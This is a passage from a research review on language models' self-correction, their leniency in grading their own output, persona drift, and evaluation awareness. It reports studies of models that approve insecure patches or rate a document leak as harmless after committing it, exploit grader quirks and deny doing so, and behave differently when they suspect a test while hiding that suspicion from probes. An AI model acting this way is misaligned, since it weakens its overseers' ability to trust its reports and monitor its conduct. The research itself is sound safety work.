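Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. On school mathematics problems with a planted reasoning error, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 65.2% when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% when it was in its own. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. Because this measure is based on a ratio, it can look large even when the model rarely corrects errors in either turn. On harder mathematics, the same model's accuracy was 18.1% and 2.0%, which gives a blind spot of 89% even though the gap is only 16 percentage points.

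Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let a developer write the start of a reply, averaged 41.4%. The table gives the 14 models' average accuracy in each version, including a third in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

| Questions | Error in the assistant's turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's turn |
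|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics with a planted error | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from model-written solutions | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

These errors came from outside the tested model, often in problems it could have solved, whereas a model's natural errors are more likely to fall where its knowledge is weak. Tsui showed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters their own mistakes in mathematics and factual answers, placing them in a user's message. The models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes, depending on the model and the dataset. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected, so accuracy in the assistant's turn is zero by construction. The corrections do show that the models had the knowledge to fix at least this share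 of the errors. It is unclear whether they lacked the knowledge to fix the rest or failed to use it.

Besides attribution, the two versions of the test differ in what is likely to come next. A reply that reads "The answer is 3" looks finished, so ending the turn is a natural continuation, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate authorship from the position of the turn, and describes the result as an effect of conversational role.

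### Steering along the role direction, and adding "Wait"

To find out how the model represents this difference, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two versions:

d = average of (activation in the assistant's turn − activation in the user's turn)

The vector d is the *conversational-role direction*. Tsui computed it for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B from the school mathematics problems. He then subtracted a multiple of d from the layer 13 activation at the error's last token when the error was in the assistant's turn. This pushes the activation towards the value it would have if a user had written the error.

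On the same problems, subtracting three times d raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, and subtracting five times d raised it to 31.4%. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4% and then to 60.8%. Subtracting random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The larger subtraction closed 47% of the accuracy gap between the model's own turn and the user's turn for Llama and 59% for Qwen, so the direction contributes causally to the blind spot but doesn't account for all of it.

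The direction also worked on the harder mathematics. On trivial questions, it raised Llama's accuracy from 13.6% to 48.6% at three times d, but only to 27.3% at five times d. At that higher strength, Llama sometimes wrote a new assistant header before its correction, as though its earlier text had become a user's message. This suggests that the direction partly represents the end of a turn, not only who wrote the text.

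Adding "Wait" was more effective than steering and reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. To test whether it worked the same way, Tsui measured how far "Wait" moved the activations along d. The shift was equivalent to subtracting 0.09 times d in Llama and 0.01 times d in Qwen, far too little to explain the improvement. "Wait" must therefore work mostly in another way, at least at layer 13, where Tsui measured the shift. One likely explanation is that in the models' training text, "Wait" often comes just before someone reconsiders. Adding "Wait" also keeps the model from ending its turn immediately. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on school mathematics to about 60%.

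Every answer in these tests contains an error, as in the tests by Silver and colleagues, so the results don't show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct answer.

### Training that reduces the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot to assistants' training examples, which rarely include self-correction. In five widely used collections, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

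As a test, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Its blind spot fell by 76.0% on average, even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics and most of the test questions were. The fall slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when its denominator, accuracy with the error in the user's turn, drops. On school mathematics, that accuracy dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%, while accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. If the denominator had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44% instead of the reported 35%.

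Reasoning models mostly have small blind spots, and some do slightly better when the error is in their own turn. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a blind spot of 11% on trivial questions and about −3% and −5% on the two mathematics sets. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on trivial questions. For several models, adding "Wait" helped nearly as much as reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.7% without it and 90.2% with it, compared with 90.8% for its reasoning counterpart.

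### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a different explanation. They treat an error as a disturbance in the activations and describe its passage from each token to the next by a matrix. Multiplying these matrices together gives an operator for the whole text. Its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, indicates whether a disturbance grows (ρ above 1) or dies out (ρ below 1) when the operator acts repeatedly. They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when κ, the relative size of the shift it causes, exceeds a threshold:

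κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The two claims conflict. For Qwen2.5 7B, Petrova and Vejsiu estimate that ρ is 1.22, which puts the threshold at about −0.1. Since κ cannot be negative, any word would trigger correction. The threshold excludes any words only when ρ is below 1, and in that case the first claim implies that there is no blind spot to correct. Their check on "Wait" uses a ρ of 0.95, so it concerns a model that has no blind spot by their own criterion. Their proof also contains an error, because they derive that κ must be below the threshold but then conclude that it must be above it.

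A more basic problem is that the theory gives each model a single ρ, whichever turn contains the error, so it cannot explain why the turn matters. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that only a user's error enters as fixed text, but in Tsui's tests the error is fixed text in both versions, and the same network processes it.

The reported measurements are inconsistent, so they don't resolve the theory's problems. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four language models, but their figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The 64.5% matches Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models.

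### Finding the answer without naming the error

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the cases in which the model failed to correct it over the next two turns. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a success only if the model identified the claim as wrong. A model can silently work around an error in its own reasoning, and this did not count as a success.

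Repeating the claim under one of these outside roles significantly increased explicit corrections in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points in the best position. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own working, but rejected it 93.3% of the time when it also appeared as a user's message. Each combination used only 30 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

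Chen and colleagues tested whether repeating the claim helped simply by pointing to the error. Repeating it inside the model's own working raised Qwen2.5 72B's rate on mathematics by only 6.7 points. The rate was 16.7% with no repetition, 33% to 40% when brackets or a neutral label separated the claim from the surrounding text, and 70% when the claim was in memory. The role therefore had an effect beyond that of visibly separating the claim.

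Final answers changed much less. Chen and colleagues found that no outside role made a significant difference to them, although a test on 30 problems could have missed a moderate one. After the request to audit, the model often recalculated correctly without mentioning the claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can check the claim but has trouble treating part of its own working as something separate that it can reject. In a critique turn, the model's report can therefore omit a fault that it has in effect already corrected. Quoting the sentence in a new message may get the model to report the fault without improving its next answer.

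### Rating its own work

Review tools often ask a model for a score or a decision. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how ten models judged code and actions, such as forwarding a confidential email. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and rated how correct it was. The software's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, in an earlier assistant turn, or in the same assistant turn as the rating.

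When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, it ranked about 1 in 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch wrongly (AUROC 0.99). This rose to about 8 in 100 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn (0.92) and 11 in 100 when it was in the same turn as the rating (0.89), mostly because GPT-5 rated failing patches higher. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even with the patch in an assistant turn. Khullar and colleagues call this leniency *self-attribution bias* and find that it is usually strongest when a model judges text it actually wrote.

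The bias can change decisions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared in their own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

Merely stating who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. Average ratings on a ten-point scale typically differed by no more than half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Khullar and colleagues varied this wording only in fresh conversations, so telling the model that it didn't write the patch might still help when the patch is in the assistant's turn.

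A model is also less likely to change its earlier answer when that answer is visible. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it either another model's advice or no advice and asked for a final choice. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when they hid its first choice and 13.1% when they left it visible. Showing Gemma its first choice also raised its confidence in that choice by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the first choice was visible and Gemma received no advice, it never changed its answer.

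### Why the two effects seem to conflict

Tsui found a large gap on errors that came from elsewhere, while Khullar and colleagues found little bias on text from elsewhere and much more on text the model had written. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. In Tsui's tests, nobody asks the model to check anything. When the error is in its own turn, the model has to contradict itself without prompting. When the error is in the user's turn, the model has to reply anyway, and the wrong answer is an obvious thing to address. The blind spot therefore mostly reflects whether the model starts a check. Khullar and colleagues always ask for a rating, so the model checks the patch whichever turn it is in, and self-attribution bias reflects how lenient that check is.

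A result from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave Gemma the simple task of picking the even number out of two, placed a wrong answer in its turn, and then asked for its final choice. Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it usually corrected a planted error in its own turn when a new message asked it to decide. In some of these trials, however, the advice also pointed to the right answer.

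Chen and colleagues asked the model for a check and still found a large effect on planted errors. But they asked it to check a whole chain of reasoning, so it had to single out one claim, whereas a request to rate a patch already specifies what to evaluate.

The role of real authorship remains unresolved. The bias could depend on the model recognising its own writing, and *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that trained assistants do recognise and react to text they generated. In one of its experiments, the prompt warns Llama 3.1 70B that researchers may have written the start of its reply and asks whether they did. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks eight models a similar question about their earlier turns. Recognition cannot fully explain the bias, because Khullar and colleagues also found some bias in computer-use scenarios where the model had not produced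 the action. A direct test would independently vary whether the model wrote the text, which turn contains it, and whether the model has to continue it or rate it.

If authorship matters in this way, scripted conversations may make self-critique look better than it is. In the chakras experiment, another model had written the answers that the assistant criticised. In a conversation that drifts naturally, the model has written the answers itself and may judge them more leniently.

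Moving the review to a fresh conversation may help only a little when the errors are not the model's own. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6 and asked the same model to find them. He scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, which was not significantly different from the 27.1% for single reviews in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly lower than the fresh-session reviews. Song had first reported that fresh-session reviews also clearly outperformed single reviews, but that advantage disappeared when he excluded a run whose records he could not verify.

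### Training a model to confess

Developers can also leave the answer in place and train the model to report on it honestly. OpenAI did this with the reports described earlier, which Joglekar and colleagues (2025) call *confessions*. Rewarding confessions separately from the answer removes a reason to hide faults. Suppose the model cheats on a task and gets full marks. If one grade covered both the answer and the confession, admitting the cheating could lower it, and training would encourage concealment. With separate rewards, the model is rewarded for an honest confession without losing any reward for the answer. The method still depends on a grader that can recognise an honest confession, since a grader that missed the cheating could reward a false denial.

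*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models seldom failed to confess when they had misbehaved. When confessing, a model still judges text in its own turn, and Khullar and colleagues name confession as an example of monitoring with implicit self-attribution. Training may offset the resulting leniency. One could test this by having the same trained model judge the same answers in a fresh conversation.

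Confession training changes the weights that also produce the answers, so it could affect the answers. Dietz and colleagues avoid this by training a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers and switch on for the review. They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of its grader and to deny doing so. One such quirk was a preference for country populations in brackets. This model never admitted the behaviour when asked to review its own answers. With the extra weights on, it flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had never learned the quirks, flagged only 46.1%.

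Much of what the reviewer used seems to have been knowledge of the quirks stored in the model's weights, which would also be available if someone pasted the answer into a new conversation with the same model. Barak and colleagues suggested that the reviewer's advantage might come from the activations the model computed while answering, but the most accurate version did not need them. Its extra weights were on while the model reread the whole conversation, so it computed new activations for its answer. This version was right 96% of the time overall, compared with 85% to 87% for versions that kept the original activations. The comparison is not clean, because the versions that kept the original activations also had less freedom to learn during training.

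## How the role of critic or evaluee changes later answers

The system prompt "You are a staunch flat-earther" changes what a model says about the shape of the Earth without giving it any information on the subject. A critique request may work in a similar way, moving the model from speaking as a god to speaking as a reviewer without stating any facts about chakras. An evaluation notice puts the model in the position of someone being examined. If the new role accounts for the better answers after a critique, the improvement could extend to questions the critique didn't address, but it could also disappear as soon as a later message changes the role again.

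### An argument and two stories

Lampinen and colleagues used two kinds of scripted text to separate the effect of a role from the effect of content. In one, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. Gemma 3 27B processes the script as though it were playing each of them in turn. After a few turns, the factuality scores on consciousness questions flipped each time Gemma switched sides.

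Late in the script, the context contains the arguments for both sides at every measurement. If the measurements reflected the accumulated evidence, they should settle or at least change gradually, so the repeated reversals fit a change of role better. But the most recent argument alternates along with the role, since it always favours the side that has just spoken. A script in which each speaker sometimes summarises the other's case would separate the effect of the role from that of the most recent argument.

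In the second kind of text, the user asks for a story and the assistant writes one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the scores on its topic. A story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious moved them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. The second story is the fairer comparison because it shares its subject with the consciousness conversation, but its weak effect might come from the fictional frame, the smaller number of turns, or the assistant never claiming anything in its own voice.

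Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role play. In their view, the representations reorganise to fit whatever role the model is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. They have not identified the mechanism.

### Personas that barely move a truth probe

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon and colleagues, found that assigning a role directly hardly moves the representations, although it should if roles drive them. They wrote system prompts for 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin, and Llama 3.3 70B took on the assigned identity every time. For each persona they prepared two sets of false statements, one that the persona would have believed and one that the persona would have rejected. The first set for Darwin included the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. Because both sets are false, a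 difference between their scores reflects the persona's opinions and not the truth.

For all 15 personas, the persona's own false beliefs scored relatively higher, but their scores stayed close to those of the other falsehoods. Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers per persona had little further effect. It raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

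The probe can detect larger shifts. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. It raised the probe's scores by 0.28 for false claims that excused historical atrocities or their perpetrators.

They also wrote a persona's false belief into the model's own turn, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The persona-trained Llama defended these beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the persona would have accepted. It often retracted the claim while staying in character. The misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time. How readily a model retracts a false claim therefore depends on how it came to make the claim.

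### What could reconcile the two results

In a third study, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues also used. The models answered either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 personas who deny basic facts. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's *default belief*, meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

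Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones when each kept its own system prompt. That test is too easy because only the false answers follow a persona prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer under the persona prompt, one earlier probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Their own probe's AUROC never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models.

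| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | Many turns of dialogue | Persona prompt or training | Persona prompt |
| Models | Mainly Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Activations read at | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn | End of a statement in the user's turn | End of the assistant's turn |
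| True and false answers on the topic | Swap sides | Stay apart | Stay apart with the new probe |

Whether the statements appear in the user's turn or the assistant's probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Von Klinski and colleagues object that statements in a user's message may be ones the model would never make itself, but Sturgeon and colleagues obtained similar results when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn, where von Klinski and colleagues also read theirs. The choice of model is an unlikely explanation too, because studies on both sides used Gemma 3 27B. The probe isn't an obvious explanation either, since Lampinen, von Klinski and their colleagues all trained their probes partly on instructions to answer falsely.

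The remaining possible explanations are the subject matter and the way the role arises. A persona prompt sets up the pretence in a sentence, whereas the chakras conversation builds it up over many turns in which the assistant speaks as itself. The stories fit the explanation based on how the role arises, since they were openly fictional and had little effect. The scripted argument fits it less well, because it was also fairly open role play and the scores still swung. Perhaps the effect depends on the assistant making claims about itself at length, whether or not they are openly part of a role play.

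Testing Gemma with one set of chakra questions and one probe could settle much of this. The questions would follow either the existing conversation, the same conversation with an opening line that calls it a role play, or a one-line prompt to act as a mystic who believes in chakras. If only the existing conversation reversed the margin, that would mean open pretence protects the representation. If both conversations reversed it and the prompt did not, the accumulated dialogue would be the cause of the reversal.

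### Whether the model's beliefs change

The case for saying that a conversation changed the model's beliefs runs as follows.

1. Before the conversation, the probe's direction reflects what the model treats as true.
2. The direction keeps this meaning throughout the conversation.
3. After the conversation, false answers on the topic score as true.
4. The model also gives those false answers when asked.
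5. A system that represents a claim as true and answers accordingly believes the claim.
6. Therefore, the conversation changed what the model believes.

Premises 3 and 4 are measurements, and the chakras experiment supports both. Premise 1 has good support from questions the probe had not seen.

Premise 2 is weaker. As on opposite day, the probe may have followed the answer expected of the character rather than the truth. We can't tell from the steady scores on general facts, because the character and the truth agree on those questions. An assistant that thinks it is a god can still hold that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. Training the probe on opposite day helps but may not be enough. On Gemma 4, von Klinski and colleagues found that one earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for known confounders but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona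 prompt.

Premise 5 depends on what counts as a belief. If beliefs have to be fairly stable, the scripted argument counts against the premise, because someone who switched sides at every turn of a debate would seem to be arguing whichever side they were assigned. Sturgeon and colleagues require more than a matching answer, so they check whether the model defends the claim when challenged and uses it in further reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues did not run these checks on Gemma after the chakras conversation, and doing so would probably help more to settle the question than another probe. If a model's beliefs are instead defined as part of its weights, no conversation could change them, and the question would be settled by definition.

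The two views lead to different predictions about what would repair a conversation. If Gemma was only playing a role, ending the role should restore its answers across the whole topic, including on claims nobody has corrected. If it held something more like a set of beliefs, each false claim might need its own correction. The partial recovery after the critique fits either view, because a margin summed over all the chakra questions doesn't show which answers recovered.

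### The Assistant Axis

The role-play view would be easier to test with a measure of the role itself. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, constructed one for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, with five system prompts and 240 questions for each, and used another model to discard answers that were out of character. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector per character, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The axis is the difference:

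Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation over the fully played characters

Lu and colleagues separately found the main direction of variation among the characters, and it closely matches this axis. Ghosts, bards and leviathans are at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other, near the default assistant. The role of critic is therefore among the closest to an assistant's normal behaviour, which may be why a critique request can bring a conversation back to that behaviour so quickly. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end, the models wrote mystical, poetic prose, much as one might expect from the chakras script.

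Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns to see what moves a model along the axis. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that set bounded tasks, requested edits, or asked technical or practical how-to questions kept the model in its default persona. Messages that moved it away included emotional disclosures, requests for a particular authorial voice, and demands that the model reflect on its own processes or describe its experience.

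The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A model's position thus seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on its position a turn earlier. The two influences can't be fully separated, because users' messages also respond to the conversation so far. Still, the result suggests that one message can change the role quickly and that the next can change it back.

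In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant range without any critique. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, after consistently answering the earlier harmful questions. Ordinary tasks can therefore undo some of the drift, but activations in the assistant range did not guarantee normal behaviour.

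A character's position on the axis is also a poor predictor of its behavior. When the first turn set up different characters, their distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the second turn (r between 0.39 and 0.52). A demon gives more harmful answers than an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant. Lu and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy, so their results don't show that a model near the assistant end answers chakra questions correctly.

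### Holding a model in the assistant role

Lu and colleagues also developed *activation capping*, which keeps a model from moving too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along that axis. If h · v is 3 and τ is 2, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h · v is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5 times v and brings the position up to 2. Unlike ordinary steering, capping doesn't change activations that are in the normal range.

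The researchers applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. With the best settings, harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary), with no overall loss on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed a conversation in which Qwen had come to encourage a user's delusions about awakening an AI, Qwen hedged instead with the cap on.

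Capping would be a useful comparison for a critique turn. If capping restored correct answers about chakras without adding any text, the role alone would have been enough to cause the errors. But capping requires access to the model's activations, so ordinary users of commercial assistants can't apply it.

### Wording a critique request

These results suggest that a critique request should be phrased as a bounded task. "Check these four claims about chakras against standard anatomy, and say which are false" resembles the messages that kept models in their default persona, while "Look deep within yourself and explain what made you say those things" resembles those that moved models away from it. The request in the chakras experiment falls between the two because it asks the model to review specific text but leaves the model to identify what was wrong with it.

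This is an untested inference. Lu and colleagues did not include critique requests as a category, and some of the demands for self-reflection they quote are confrontational, accusing the model of "still performing" its constraints. A calm request for a general review may not have the same effect. Naming the claims may also lead the model to overlook faults that the user hasn't noticed. A sensible test would start two runs from the same drifted conversation, send a list of claims in one and an open-ended request for self-examination in the other, and then ask the model in both about claims that weren't on the list.

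### Telling a model that it is being evaluated

The request in the chakras experiment also included a notice that the model had been under evaluation. The clearest evidence on such notices comes from *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026). They gave four open-weight models, including Gemma 3 27B, harmful and harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, each preceded by one of several notes. Compared with no note, refusals changed as follows, in percentage points averaged over models and languages.

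| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| This is a formal safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The models refused more harmful requests under the explicit notice, in every combination of model and language. Being watched had a small effect on its own, and most of the increase came from the suggestion that someone was judging the model's safety. The notice also made the models refuse a few more harmless requests. This loosely resembles the chakras result, where the critique improved scores on one topic and lowered them on another.

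Telling a model that it is being evaluated can affect its estimates as well as its refusals. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for figures such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause. Adding a sentence that described the prompt as part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior" greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models that received it. The bias fell almost to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and overshot to become negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sentence may have worked partly by drawing attention to the odd remark about donations, and a vaguer notice might have less effect.

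But test awareness doesn't always make a model more careful. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained a probe on passages where a model's reasoning mentioned being tested. They then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken the direction the probe had found. The table shows the share of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a named university, that each model carried out.

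| Model | Unedited | More test awareness | Less test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Greater awareness of being tested made all three models more compliant, though Qwen3 only slightly. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model may try to please the examiner or ignore consequences it considers unreal. A notice that mentions safety, like the one in Garg and colleagues' study, presumably leads a model to treat caution as the correct response, whereas a general sense of being tested can lead it to treat a harmful request as an exercise. The chakras request mentions only an "evaluation" and doesn't specify what the model is supposed to do well.

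The effect may be small in other settings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding statements of evaluation awareness to open-weight models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers.

Context can also change a model's judgments when it acts as critic. *Context Over Content* (2026) gave three automated judges a notice that models with consistently high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users. All three shifted their verdicts, mostly in the same direction. A user who mentions the stakes when asking for a critique may therefore get a different assessment of the same answers.

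### Suspicion without a notice

A model may suspect that it is being tested even if nobody has told it, and it may not mention this. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. So if a model doesn't mention being tested in its critique, that is weak evidence that it suspects nothing.

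A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also hard to read from its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that the scores of its evaluation probes barely correlated with what the models wrote about being tested. Steering along the same directions did make the models mention it more, so the directions had some causal influence. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create cases with a known answer by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, without discussing it. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate of the sign from 5.0% to 94.3%. Yet none of the ten linear probes they tested, nor two other kinds of method, could reliably predict when the sign would appear from the earlier activations. Researchers who want to know whether such a notice is still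 affecting a conversation therefore have to rely mainly on behaviour.

### Whether the improvement outlasts the notice

A notice does not affect a new chat, but it can keep influencing replies in the chat where it appears. The results on the Assistant Axis suggest that this influence may fade as newer messages set a different role. However, the experiments by Garg, Betley and their colleagues measured only the reply to the prompt that contained the notice.

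Removing a notice that a model is being evaluated may not stop the model from suspecting it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told they were in real use still put the probability of being evaluated at 15% to 55%. If good behaviour depends on that suspicion, removing it could make the behaviour worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a relevant experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering against features for fake or suspicious content made the model mention being tested much less often, and misaligned behaviour increased.

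The questions used to measure recovery could themselves keep the model suspecting that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed much more evaluation awareness on traditional tests than in real users' conversations or close simulations of them. A list of balanced yes/no questions looks like a traditional test, so a model may answer it more carefully than it would answer a user who mentions chakras in passing. Some of the later questions should therefore be worded like ordinary user messages.

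If a notice that it will be judged leads the model to write a more accurate critique, the corrections stay in the context and can still improve later answers after the notice stops having any effect. This could be tested by keeping the same critique and removing the notice. Correct later answers would show that the critique was enough. If the answers were correct only while the notice remained, the model would have been responding to the prospect of being judged, and a user who relied on the notice would have to keep it in the conversation.

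## Why recovery is often partial

A change of role could explain why one critique moved Gemma's chakra margin so quickly, but not why the margin stopped short of zero. Other research suggests four possible reasons. Behaviour may carry over from one turn to the next. The earlier turns may act as evidence, and a single critique may be too little to outweigh them. A prompt may be unable to reverse some of what changed. Finally, the conversation may hold the model at a level of drift that a correction reduces but doesn't eliminate.

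### Carryover between turns

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's behaviour in one turn predicts its behaviour in the next. They used three open-weight models of 8 to 20 billion parameters and six sets of questions, two each for false answers, refusals and sycophancy (deferring to the user instead of the facts). For each model and set, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, placing similar questions next to each other, and marked whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested.

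They then treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain. The model is always in one of two states, showing the behaviour or not, and the chance of each state in the next turn depends only on the current one. Their measure of carryover is the trace of the table of transition probabilities, which is the sum of the two chances of staying put:

trace = P(behaviour | behaviour before) + P(no behaviour | no behaviour before)

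If the previous turn makes no difference, a model that shows the behaviour with probability p has staying probabilities of p and 1 − p, so the trace, which is their sum, is 1. Any excess over 1 is the difference the previous turn makes. On the refusal set SORRY-Bench, for example, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, which gives a trace of 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The mean trace over all six sets was 1.31.

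The staying probability also gives the average length of an unbroken run, which is 1 / (1 − probability of staying).

| Question set | Chance that the behaviour continues | Average run, in turns | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 10 | 1.57 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 9.1 | 1.59 |
| False answers, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 0.55 | 2.2 | 1.33 |
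| False answers, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 1.8 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.14 |

Long runs of refusals are partly due to the models' high overall refusal rate, not just carryover from earlier answers. The models refused 73% of the SORRY-Bench requests, so runs of refusals would average 3.7 turns even if every answer were independent of the last.

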